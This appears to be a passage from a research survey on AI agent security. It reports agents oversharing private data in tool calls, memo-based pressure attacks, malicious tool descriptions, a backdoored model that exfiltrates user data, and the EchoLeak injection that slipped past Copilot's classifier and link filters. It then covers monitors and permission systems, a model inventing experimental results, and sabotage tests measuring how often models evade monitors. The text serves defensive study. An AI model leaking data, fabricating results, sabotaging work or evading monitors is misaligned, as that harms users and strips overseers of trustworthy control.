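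Hu and colleagues ran nine agents on invented business tasks with no attacker. The agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the tasks, but they often passed private facts to tools that didn't need them. They did this most in support tickets, where they disclosed a fact in about 51% of the cases where they should have withheld it, and in handoff notes to other teams, where the rate was about 35%.

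*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a single value *d*, where *s* is its source, *p* the purpose of the call, *r* the recipient and *f* the argument field.

violation(d, s, p, r, f) = present(d) ∧ generated(d, f) ∧ ¬allow(s, d, p, r, f)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A violation occurs when the value was in the material the model read, the model put it into the field, and the policy doesn't allow that value to go from that source to that recipient, in that field, for that purpose. It is also a violation if the model put in something derived from the value in a way the policy forbids. In the email to the supplier, *d* is the bank details, *s* the customer database, *p* getting technical help, *r* the supplier and *f* the body of the message. The rule has no term for how useful the value is to the task.

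A violation is not yet a disclosure, because a monitor can still block the proposed call.

### Oversharing without an attacker

In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks what the weather will be like near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's full name and address. The service needs only the city and the date, and it can infer from the rest that the user probably has cancer. A relevance judge would have little reason to object, since the full address is at least as useful for the forecast as the city.

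Filters for personal data often miss this kind of leak because they look for patterns such as phone numbers, and a hospital's name doesn't match any of them. The tools also make oversharing easy. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a survey of 2,344 tool specifications written for OpenAI's GPTs, in which 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field, such as "notes" or "context". An agent can put almost anything in such a field without making the call invalid.

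When Li and Xu tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B on 20 everyday requests, 81–88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. Newer models did little better in Fu and Fu's tests on travel, shopping and healthcare tasks. On ordinary tasks without protection, four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.7-Code, sent 84% of the values they should have withheld or asked about. On tasks with stricter privacy limits, they sent 76%. They completed about 96% of the tasks.

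### A memo that claims to need the data

Dong and colleagues studied attacks that encourage this oversharing. The attacker can't change the tool or the user's request, but can influence a document that the agent reads, such as a checklist or a compliance memo. The attacker uses the document to claim that the task requires certain private values. The agent still does the user's task with the correct tool, so the attack affects only what goes into the arguments.

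In a made-up pre-launch review, the model had to draft the background for a product offer. It had an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and the tool had fields that could hold them. The policy prohibited sending any of these details.

Dong and colleagues tested six levels of pressure to include the values. The lowest had empty fields for the values but no memo. The second asked for age information, preferably as a bracket, and the third listed all the profile fields as required. The fourth added that leaving them out would block the launch, and the fifth threatened an audit and rejection. At the highest level, a supposed compliance lead overrode any instruction to omit them.

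They combined these with four levels of policy and ran each of the 24 combinations once on each of five models (two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic), for a total of 120 sessions. A session counted as a leak if at least one of the four values appeared word for word in the arguments.

| Restriction in the model's prompt | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (the prohibition existed only in the researchers' records) | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
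| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Do not send these four values unless authorised | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| The same ban, tied to purpose and destination and ranked above any memo | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

Protected values appeared in 60 of the 120 sessions, and in 40 of the 90 where the prompt contained a restriction. When a model leaked, it leaked an average of 3.25 of the four values in the profile.

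Under the strictest policy, neither DeepSeek model leaked, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of their 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of its six sessions, the same rate as with no restriction. A developer who had tested the policy's wording only on DeepSeek would have wrongly concluded that it prevented leaks.

These rates are rough because Dong and colleagues ran only one session for each combination of model, pressure and policy, so a single session moves a model's rate under a given policy by almost 17 percentage points. All the sessions used variations of one task with invented profiles, and the researchers captured the proposed calls on their own computer, so no data left it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest leak rate, 5 of 24, partly because the software could recover arguments from only 14 of its responses. The researchers also don't report leaks by level of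 pressure, so we can't tell how much the memo added to the effect of the empty fields.

The results show that a written instruction isn't a dependable barrier. Like the planted text in Section 4, the memo could also mislead a relevance judge.

### Leaks that the model's prose does not mention

A model's writing may not show that it is about to break a rule. Dong and colleagues searched each response for wording that admitted an exception, such as a reference to the prohibition together with a reason for going against it. The two DeepSeek models leaked private data in 26 sessions without using such wording in any of them.

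Wording was a poor guide for the other models too. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a prohibition along with necessity or hesitation in about 42% of its sessions, but leaked in only half that many. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in two-thirds of its sessions and leaked in three-quarters. The search looked for certain kinds of words, and a language model reading the same responses might have done better. But the tool call arguments contained direct evidence of all 60 leaks, so a monitor that reads only prose misses the best evidence available. Users miss it too when an application shows them the agent's final answer and the name of the tool, but not the arguments.

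### Changing only the private value

Searching for exact copies of private data misses indirect leaks. A model could leave out a customer's income but use it to choose between a "standard" and a "luxury" offer, and the recipient could then work out roughly what the customer earns.

Dong and colleagues tested for this counterfactually, by changing only the private value and checking whether the output changed. They gave the two DeepSeek models customers with incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000, under a policy that prohibited any use of income. They used two levels of pressure and repeated each case five times, for 60 calls in total.

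The models varied their wording at random, so different arguments did not show that income had affected a call. The arguments differed in 58 of the 60 pairs of calls that differed only in income, but they also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income. A monitor that treated any difference as a leak would have raised a false alarm almost every time.

The researchers therefore checked the fields where the influence of income would matter. The product tier was "standard" in all 60 calls, no call contained the income itself, and no relevant field varied with income by more than chance could explain (the smallest p-value was 0.118).

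A null result like this could also mean that the test could not detect an effect. To rule that out, Dong and colleagues ran 30 more calls with a policy that allowed the models to match the tier to the customer's income. The models chose the expected tier every time, so the test would have detected a clear influence on that field. The null result still covers only two models, one policy and a few fields.

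### Tools and models built to collect data

While the tool in the product-offer study was legitimate, *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious tool that a user installs by mistake. Such a tool can't normally read the user's conversation with the agent, because it receives only the arguments the agent passes. The researchers trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions that make an agent choose the tool and pass it the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools.

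When the attack targeted the user's request, an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B chose the malicious tool for 92% of test users, then copied the request almost word for word into the tool's arguments. The same tool descriptions worked 60–82% of the time on six other models, including GPT-5.1. In a harder test, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases, and in those cases it handed over most of the conversation. The tool's code was a harmless stand-in, so these figures measure what the agent would have given away.

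Four detectors that scan tool descriptions missed 97–100% of the malicious ones, which read like ordinary documentation and contained no obvious commands. A relevance check that relied on the description would miss them too, because the attacker wrote the description of what the tool needs. Jia, Wang and colleagues suggest checking the arguments of the call instead, but point out that tools often legitimately need some of the conversation, so a strict filter would block useful work.

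The attacker can also tamper with the agent's model, as in the previous section. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained three open models to leak a user's stored details when a question contained certain ordinary words from a chosen field, such as Alzheimer's care. The model looks up the details, hides them in a request to the attacker's server that looks like a search, and answers the question helpfully.

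The hidden behaviour activated in more than 94% of cases in every configuration. With triggers of two or more words, it activated by mistake on at most 0.3% of general questions, and the models lost less than 1% on a standard chat benchmark. The safety filters that Zhang and Pei tested didn't prevent the leak because the filters inspect the text a search returns, while the private data is in the outgoing request.

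Zhang and Pei also estimate how leaks add up when the attacker's server returns text that prompts the agent to ask the user for more details. Over five rounds, they expect a fully cooperative user to lose about 7.8 of 10 personal details, but only 2.6 if the user has a 50% chance of ceasing to cooperate each round. They calculated these figures from separate measurements and did not observe them in real conversations. The attack requires an agent with stored user data and unrestricted internet access.

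### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In 2025, the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee a single email. The firm named the flaw EchoLeak and described it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

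The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about a work topic, Copilot searched the mailbox and could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine material. The email contained an instruction to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. Copilot included that address in its answer as the location of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

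Copilot sent the data out in a web address in its answer rather than in the argument of a tool call. But the address served the same purpose as an argument, because it was an ordinary field for the model to fill in, in software that was working normally. Copilot was allowed to read the information to answer its user, but not to send it to a stranger.

Microsoft's classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions, but the email was worded as though for its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot also removed links to outside sites, and the browser page loaded images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found ways around both restrictions. Ravia argues that the real warning sign was that text from outside the company was directing the use of data from inside it.

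Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates it as critical, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes the attack as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use. The researchers extracted the data as a demonstration, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. In June 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a record of another flaw through which an attacker could obtain information from Copilot over a network.

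### Checking each value before it leaves

Dong and colleagues propose a reference monitor, a program that every tool call must pass through before it runs. For each tool, a developer registers the destination and the fields it may receive. Each protected value has a record of its source and permitted uses, and the current task supplies the purpose. The monitor ignores the model's explanations and any claims of authority in documents, so the compliance memo would have no effect on it.

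When the agent proposes a call, the monitor searches every argument for protected values and applies the violation rule to each one it finds. It can block the call, ask the user, replace or remove the value, or let the call through. It also detects derived values that a developer has registered. For example, if "premium" stands for an income of $175,000, and the policy allows that label to be used for financing but not for marketing, the monitor blocks any marketing call that contains it.

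There is little evidence of how well this monitor would work in a real agent. Dong and colleagues tested it on replayed calls based on 12 existing sessions, rather than running it during the 120 sessions. It blocked all 12 calls that copied a prohibited profile. In a second check, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorised ones. These results confirm that the monitor follows its rules when its records are complete. But it would miss a paraphrase, such as "in her early forties" for an age of 42, unless someone had registered that phrase.

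Fu and Fu tested a similar system, ArguShield, more thoroughly. It checks where each value came from, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether the recipient is appropriate. It sends only values that pass all three checks. If a value may be useful but the user hasn't clearly agreed to share it, ArguShield asks first. It removes the rest.

With ArguShield, the share of values wrongly sent without asking fell from 84% to 9% on ordinary tasks and from 76% to 6% on the stricter ones, while task success stayed at 97%. Instructing the models to protect privacy stopped slightly more leaks, but task success fell to about 75% and 69%. ArguShield also cut wrongly sent values from 84% to 3% on tool definitions from 26 real servers, and from 75% to 13% on 123 tasks from another research group.

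Fu and Fu then removed the three checks one at a time. Removing the relevance check hardly changed the leak rate, although ArguShield asked the user more unnecessary questions. Removing the provenance check raised the leak rate sharply, and removing the recipient check raised it most. The comparison slightly understates the contribution of relevance, because the recipient check also considers what the tool is for. Still, it is the most direct evidence here that checking relevance does little to prevent leaks of private data, and that checking the data's source and destination matters more.

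ArguShield's success depends partly on its users. It referred about a fifth of all values to them, and the 97% figure was measured with a simulated user who approved every request. Real users may get into the habit of approving everything, as the testers in Section 1 seemed to. Refusing every request would be safer, and task success was still 93% when the simulated user did so.

A monitor can sometimes replace a private value with a less revealing one instead of asking the user or blocking the call. Li and Xu's system does this for the weather query, changing the hospital's address to "New York, NY". The user still gets the forecast without revealing the hospital to the weather service. But the system has to detect private values first, and its basic version detected direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, only about 43% of the time.

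## Permissions and data-flow rules

In a relevance check, a model judges each action as it comes up. A developer can instead decide beforehand what the agent may do and enforce that with ordinary code. Permissions limit which operations an agent may perform, which resources it may use and which recipients it may send to, while data-flow rules limit where data from a given source may go. Both apply regardless of how useful an action is, so they can block some harmful actions that would help with the task.

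### Least privilege, level by level

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should hold only the privileges it needs for the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. The paper's main example is a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one code repository. A common type of GitHub access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them on every repository the user can access. In one reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent with this kind of access to publish the contents of its user's private repositories.

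A developer can restrict an agent at several levels:

| Level | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | It has an email tool but no payment tool |
| Calls | It may send at most three emails during the repair |
| Arguments | It may email only the finance manager and the accounting software's supplier |
| Data | Bank details may go to the accounting system but not to the supplier |
| Sub-agents | A helper that searches the logs gets no email tool |

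A sentence in the agent's instructions doesn't count as a permission, because the model can ignore it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agent instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

A restriction can also be lost between the policy and the service that carries out the action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. But the system then gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. The credential is valid, so the mail service accepts it and would deliver any message to anyone.

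### Three calls under one policy

A short policy for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Tool | Allowed if |
|---|---|
| Read a file | The file is in the export folder or the log folder |
| Edit a file | The file is in the export folder |
| Query customer records | The query changes nothing |
| Send an email | The recipient is the finance manager or the supplier's support address |
| Any other tool | Never |

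Suppose the agent proposes three calls:

- It edits a file in the export folder to put the day before the month. The policy allows this.
- It tries to open a locked folder by logging in with a colleague's password. The policy blocks this because no rule covers logging in. A perfect relevance judge would have passed the call, since it helps with the repair.
- It emails the supplier's support address to ask for help and pastes in customers' bank details. The policy allows this because the recipient is on the list.

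A rule that blocks anything formatted like an account number would catch the most obvious leaks, but it would have the same weakness as the pattern filters in Section 6.

### How Progent drafts and enforces rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft a policy for each request, because writing them all by hand would take too long. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read any outside text. It writes rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the rules, applying the forbidding rules first and blocking any call that no rule allows. The agent gets a message explaining the refusal and can try another way.

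Some requests don't specify everything the agent will need. In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes a wider policy.

Progent then has to decide whether the change needs approval. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ the proposed policy. The change takes effect automatically only if

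A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, does the comparison. Access to Slack is an expansion, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can limit messages to that name, and this narrowing needs no approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may be fooled into proposing a rule for it, but the solver will identify the proposal as an expansion.

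Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark from Section 2, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these 2025 results, GPT-4o both ran the agent and drafted the rules. With an agent running on the somewhat newer Claude Sonnet 4, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The approval step contributed little to the main results because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed that policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

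### Relevance in the drafting

The model drafts the rules by working out which tools and arguments the request calls for. This is still a judgement of relevance, but the model makes it before an attacker can influence it, and a person can read and correct the resulting list.

The judgement can still be wrong when a malicious tool seems closely related to the task. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved such tools, which also had names and descriptions resembling those of harmless tools. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to spot these tools without knowing which ones to trust. Rules they wrote by hand, with that knowledge, stopped every attack.

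Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield's test as "a relevance criterion rather than an independent grant of authority". A drafted policy also grants no authority, however relevant its rules are, until someone entitled to approve it has approved it. For the invoice repair, a model could easily draft a rule letting the agent email the supplier, since asking the supplier for help is sensible, but the manager might never have agreed to that rule.

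### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

Agents don't reliably keep to least privilege on their own. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any one tool could complete the task, but three had more privileges than the task required. The researchers made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, and recorded whether the agent moved to a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

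Six of the models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 tasks after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The measure is strict, since someone who has seen two tools fail might reasonably try a different kind.

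Training two small models to refuse harmful requests hardly helped. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Instructions to prefer weaker tools helped somewhat, but less as failures accumulated. Training on tool choice itself worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

A relevance check would let an agent use a powerful tool even when a weaker one is enough, because both complete the task. A permission rule can block the powerful tool, provided that whoever writes the policy knows the weaker one is enough.

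### Labels that travel with the data

The email to the supplier got through because the policy didn't track where the bank details came from. FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or could contain an attacker's text. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. For the invoice repair, the labels might be:

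| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank details | Trusted | Manager, accounting system |
| Error log | Trusted | Manager, accounting system, supplier |
| Note that a customer typed into their own record | Untrusted | Manager |

When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. For an email containing both the log and the bank details:

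{manager, accounting system} ∩ {manager, accounting system, supplier} = {manager, accounting system}

The supplier is not in the resulting set, so a rule that checks the recipient against that set blocks the email. Costa and colleagues call this rule the confidentiality policy. Their other basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are based entirely on trusted data.

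A developer has to choose how to combine the two conditions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a tool send data out if the call meets either one. They reason that a disclosure decided on trusted data alone is intentional. This rule suits a defence against attackers, but the invoice agent might paste the bank details into its email without any attacker's help. If it had read only trusted data, the rule would let the email through. To block it, the developer would have to require both conditions, or at least the one on recipients.

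Labels can also block too much. Nobody can tell exactly which inputs influenced a model's output, so the simplest approach gives the output the combined labels of everything the model has read. Under this approach, an agent that had read one customer's note could no longer take any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by replacing restricted data with a named variable. The agent can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents, or ask a second model without tools to read it and store the answer in another variable. If the agent needs to see the answer, the system can limit it to yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to include an instruction.

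### What FIDES guarantees, and what it costs

If the labels and policies are correct, no injection, however persuasive, can make the agent send data in a way they prohibit. This guarantee assumes that the user, the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover malicious tools like those in Section 6. It also covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data that influenced its decisions.

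Injections can also spoil an agent's work without breaking a rule. Costa et al. give the example of an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. A hostile email could make the model that writes the summary return an empty one, which the agent would then send to the right person.

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded once the policies were on. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed when not under attack. The last column is estimated from the other four.

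| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | All 97 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | about 82 |
| Labels and policies, no variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | about 41 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | about 52 |

Some of this loss is intentional. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies prohibit when the file is untrusted. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

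### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, plans the whole task before it reads any outside data. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The program can call a second model, which has no tools, to extract facts from outside text. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks the developer's rules before every tool call.

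Suppose the program reads a channel's messages, extracts Bob's email address and sends Bob a note. An injection in the messages can't add a step to the program, but it can replace Bob's address with the attacker's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, shows that the extracted address keeps its untrusted label, so a rule can block its use as a recipient.

In tests reported in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, even with no such rules enabled. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. But it finds that an attacker can still use false information on the screen to make the program take whichever of its planned branches suits the attacker. The adapted design kept at most 57% of the performance of large commercial models.

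According to Kolluri and colleagues, agents complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo when they use systems like FIDES and CaMeL. The invoice repair would be particularly awkward for CaMeL, because the agent can't plan a repair until it has read the error log. FIDES would let the agent read an untrusted log but restrict what it could do afterwards.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. The check can enforce rules about order, for example that an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL on its own would detect the missing approval only after running every step before the disconnection.

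### What happens to the rules when agents delegate

An agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent, which then needs permissions of its own. Surapani and colleagues hold that authority should only shrink as agents pass it on. But that rule isn't enough to enforce a limit that several agents share. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two others, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items instead of one. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it.

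Labels can get lost in the same handover. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then wrote them into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

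The researchers' solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last two rates are close, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. Agents complete fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the loss is smaller with stronger models.

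A single agent can also lose labels when it condenses a long history to save space. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, the stored memory kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust it. But if every label is kept, each piece of data eventually carries all of them, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

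### Approval requests

Most of these systems can ask a person when a rule blocks a call, which recovers some of the lost tasks. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes how lost tasks should be counted, because without labels a cautious developer would have the agent ask before every consequential action. They therefore counted only the tasks that an agent running on o3-mini completed without asking anyone. The ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

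Prudentia, which builds on FIDES, shows the agent the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. A ten-item to-do list then needs one request instead of ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks. But if a user vouches for a poisoned list, all ten actions go ahead.

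The comparison favours labels partly because it assumes that the ordinary agent asks before every action. Many developers instead use an automated monitor, like Anthropic's in Section 1, which lets most actions through without asking.

Fewer permission requests would help only if people read them. Parkinson and colleagues mention a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but the testers in Section 1 also approved most of the plainly dangerous commands.

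### What the rules leave open

Broad tasks need broad permissions. Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant can summarise issues with read access to one repository, but the user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. A vague request like "sort out the invoices" weakens a drafted policy as well as a relevance check.

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time, at a price that rises with the power it already holds. They would also forbid an agent to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out in one session. The invoice agent couldn't do its job in a single session under that rule, because it reads customers' notes, handles bank details and sends email. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the proposal.

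Permissions also don't ensure that the work they allow is done well. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no more privileges than the task itself, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid ones. The invoice agent could edit the export code so that it silently drops a few invoices each month. The edit needs no extra tool and sends no data to anyone, and the agent could make it without having read any untrusted text. The policy would allow the edit because the file is in the export folder, which is also why it allows the date correction.

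## Subtle sabotage of the result the user asked for

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models against prompt injection, gives an example from a benchmark for AI agents. The agent has to diagnose a patient by asking questions and requesting tests. Some of the text it reads comes from an attacker, who wants a wrong diagnosis that sounds medically plausible. The agent reports nonspecific proctitis, an inflammation of the rectum, when the reference answer is second-degree internal haemorrhoids.

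The user asked for a diagnosis and got one, so a relevance check has no off-topic step to flag. Permissions don't help either, because rules about tools or recipients can't determine which diagnosis is correct.

Chen and colleagues collected 481 injections that were close in meaning to the user's task. Without a defence, the open model Qwen3.6-27B followed 58.8% of them. MetaSecAlign, the trained defence from Section 2, barely changed this (55.1%), while their method, SecPO, lowered it to 12.3%. Across all 1,838 cases, the rates were 50.8% with no defence, 45.9% with MetaSecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO, which implies about 48%, 43% and 6% for the injections further from the task. Being close to the task therefore made injections a little more successful against the undefended model and roughly doubled their success rate against SecPO.

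SecPO trains the model to respond to a request that comes with an injection as the original model would have responded without one, so it doesn't depend on whether an instruction is relevant. The developer has to mark which text is untrusted. The method can help only when planted text causes the wrong answer, and not when the model skews the result by itself or makes a mistake.

### Sabotage or honest error

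*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) defines research sabotage as any deliberate action that leads an experiment to an incorrect main conclusion. The action can come at any stage, from designing the experiment to presenting its results. Under this definition, sabotage differs from error only in being deliberate, and a finished report rarely contains evidence of intent. The medical agent's report could have been word for word the same if the agent had misread a test by accident.

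Honest errors are also common enough to hide sabotage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that its Mythos 5.2 model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology research, such as citing literature that is only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. A saboteur could do the same to send a research team in the wrong direction.

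Some false results are hard to classify as either honest mistakes or sabotage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an early version that wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a browser game. It reported that the second won decisively "in my runs", but it had no tools for running code. A technique that translates a model's internal activity into words indicated that the model was knowingly inventing the result. Inventing a result is worse than an honest mistake, but there was no sign that the model was trying to leave the user with the worse strategy.

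The company that runs a model can also cause failures that look like sabotage. Anthropic denies that it trains Claude to sabotage work. But in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, Kowalski (2026) points to a hidden limit in June and a disclosed one in November. Kowalski also points to research tests in which Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment 63% of the time.

With so many other explanations, one wrong result is weak evidence of sabotage. As an invented example, suppose that one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur that skews every analysis, and that honest agents skew 2% of theirs by mistake. If an agent produces a skewed analysis, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is a saboteur:

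0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.048, or about 1 in 21.

If the same agent skews three separate analyses, 0.02 becomes 0.02³ and the chance rises to about 99%. This assumes honest errors are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that misreads a date field once will probably misread it every time. So one repeated flaw is much weaker evidence of sabotage than several flaws that have different causes but all favour the same conclusion.

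Nobody has a good estimate of how common saboteurs really are. Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research in the deployments it tested, although models sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no overtly malicious actions, but it may have missed some.

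### Tests that instruct the model to do harm

Because models rarely sabotage work unprompted, most evaluations tell them to do it and measure how well they succeed. In 2024, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models could sabotage code, mislead people and deliberately underperform. SHADE-Arena, published by Kutasov and colleagues in 2025, gives an agent a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tells it to complete both without making a monitor suspicious.

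Anthropic ran SHADE-Arena on Mythos 5.1 in 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor. It also ran LinuxArena, a similar test in which the agent does software engineering or system administration on a real Linux machine. The table shows the share of attempts in which Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task and the monitor's suspicion score stayed below the threshold.

| Test | Condition | Undetected harm |
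|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Monitor could not read the agent's reasoning | About 25% |
| SHADE-Arena | Monitor could read it | 16–17% |
| LinuxArena | Agent worked without extended reasoning | About 22% |
| LinuxArena | Agent used extended reasoning | About 13% |

When the rate is 25%, the other 75% of attempts includes many that failed to do the harm, as well as those the monitor caught. In LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts under the conditions where it was hardest to detect. The monitor therefore missed somewhat less than half of the completed side tasks. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate with these results, so we can't tell how much ordinary work the monitor would have flagged.

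The rates also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an undetected rate of about 4–5% for that model on SHADE-Arena under realistic conditions. In September, the same model scored 16–17%, about as high as Mythos 5.1. By then Anthropic had a newer monitor, which should have made the test harder, but it had also searched automatically for the instructions that produced the most undetected harm. A low score may only mean that testers haven't yet found the instructions that would raise it.

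These tests are only indirect evidence about sabotage of the requested result. The harmful side tasks in LinuxArena include stealing a password or weakening a firewall. The agent adds this harm to the requested work, which can still turn out well, much like the backdoored patches in Section 5.

### Auditing a whole research project

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether people can detect a sabotaged result. For each of 10 new research questions, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first ran an honest project, then tried to reach a different main conclusion through sabotage. This produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones.

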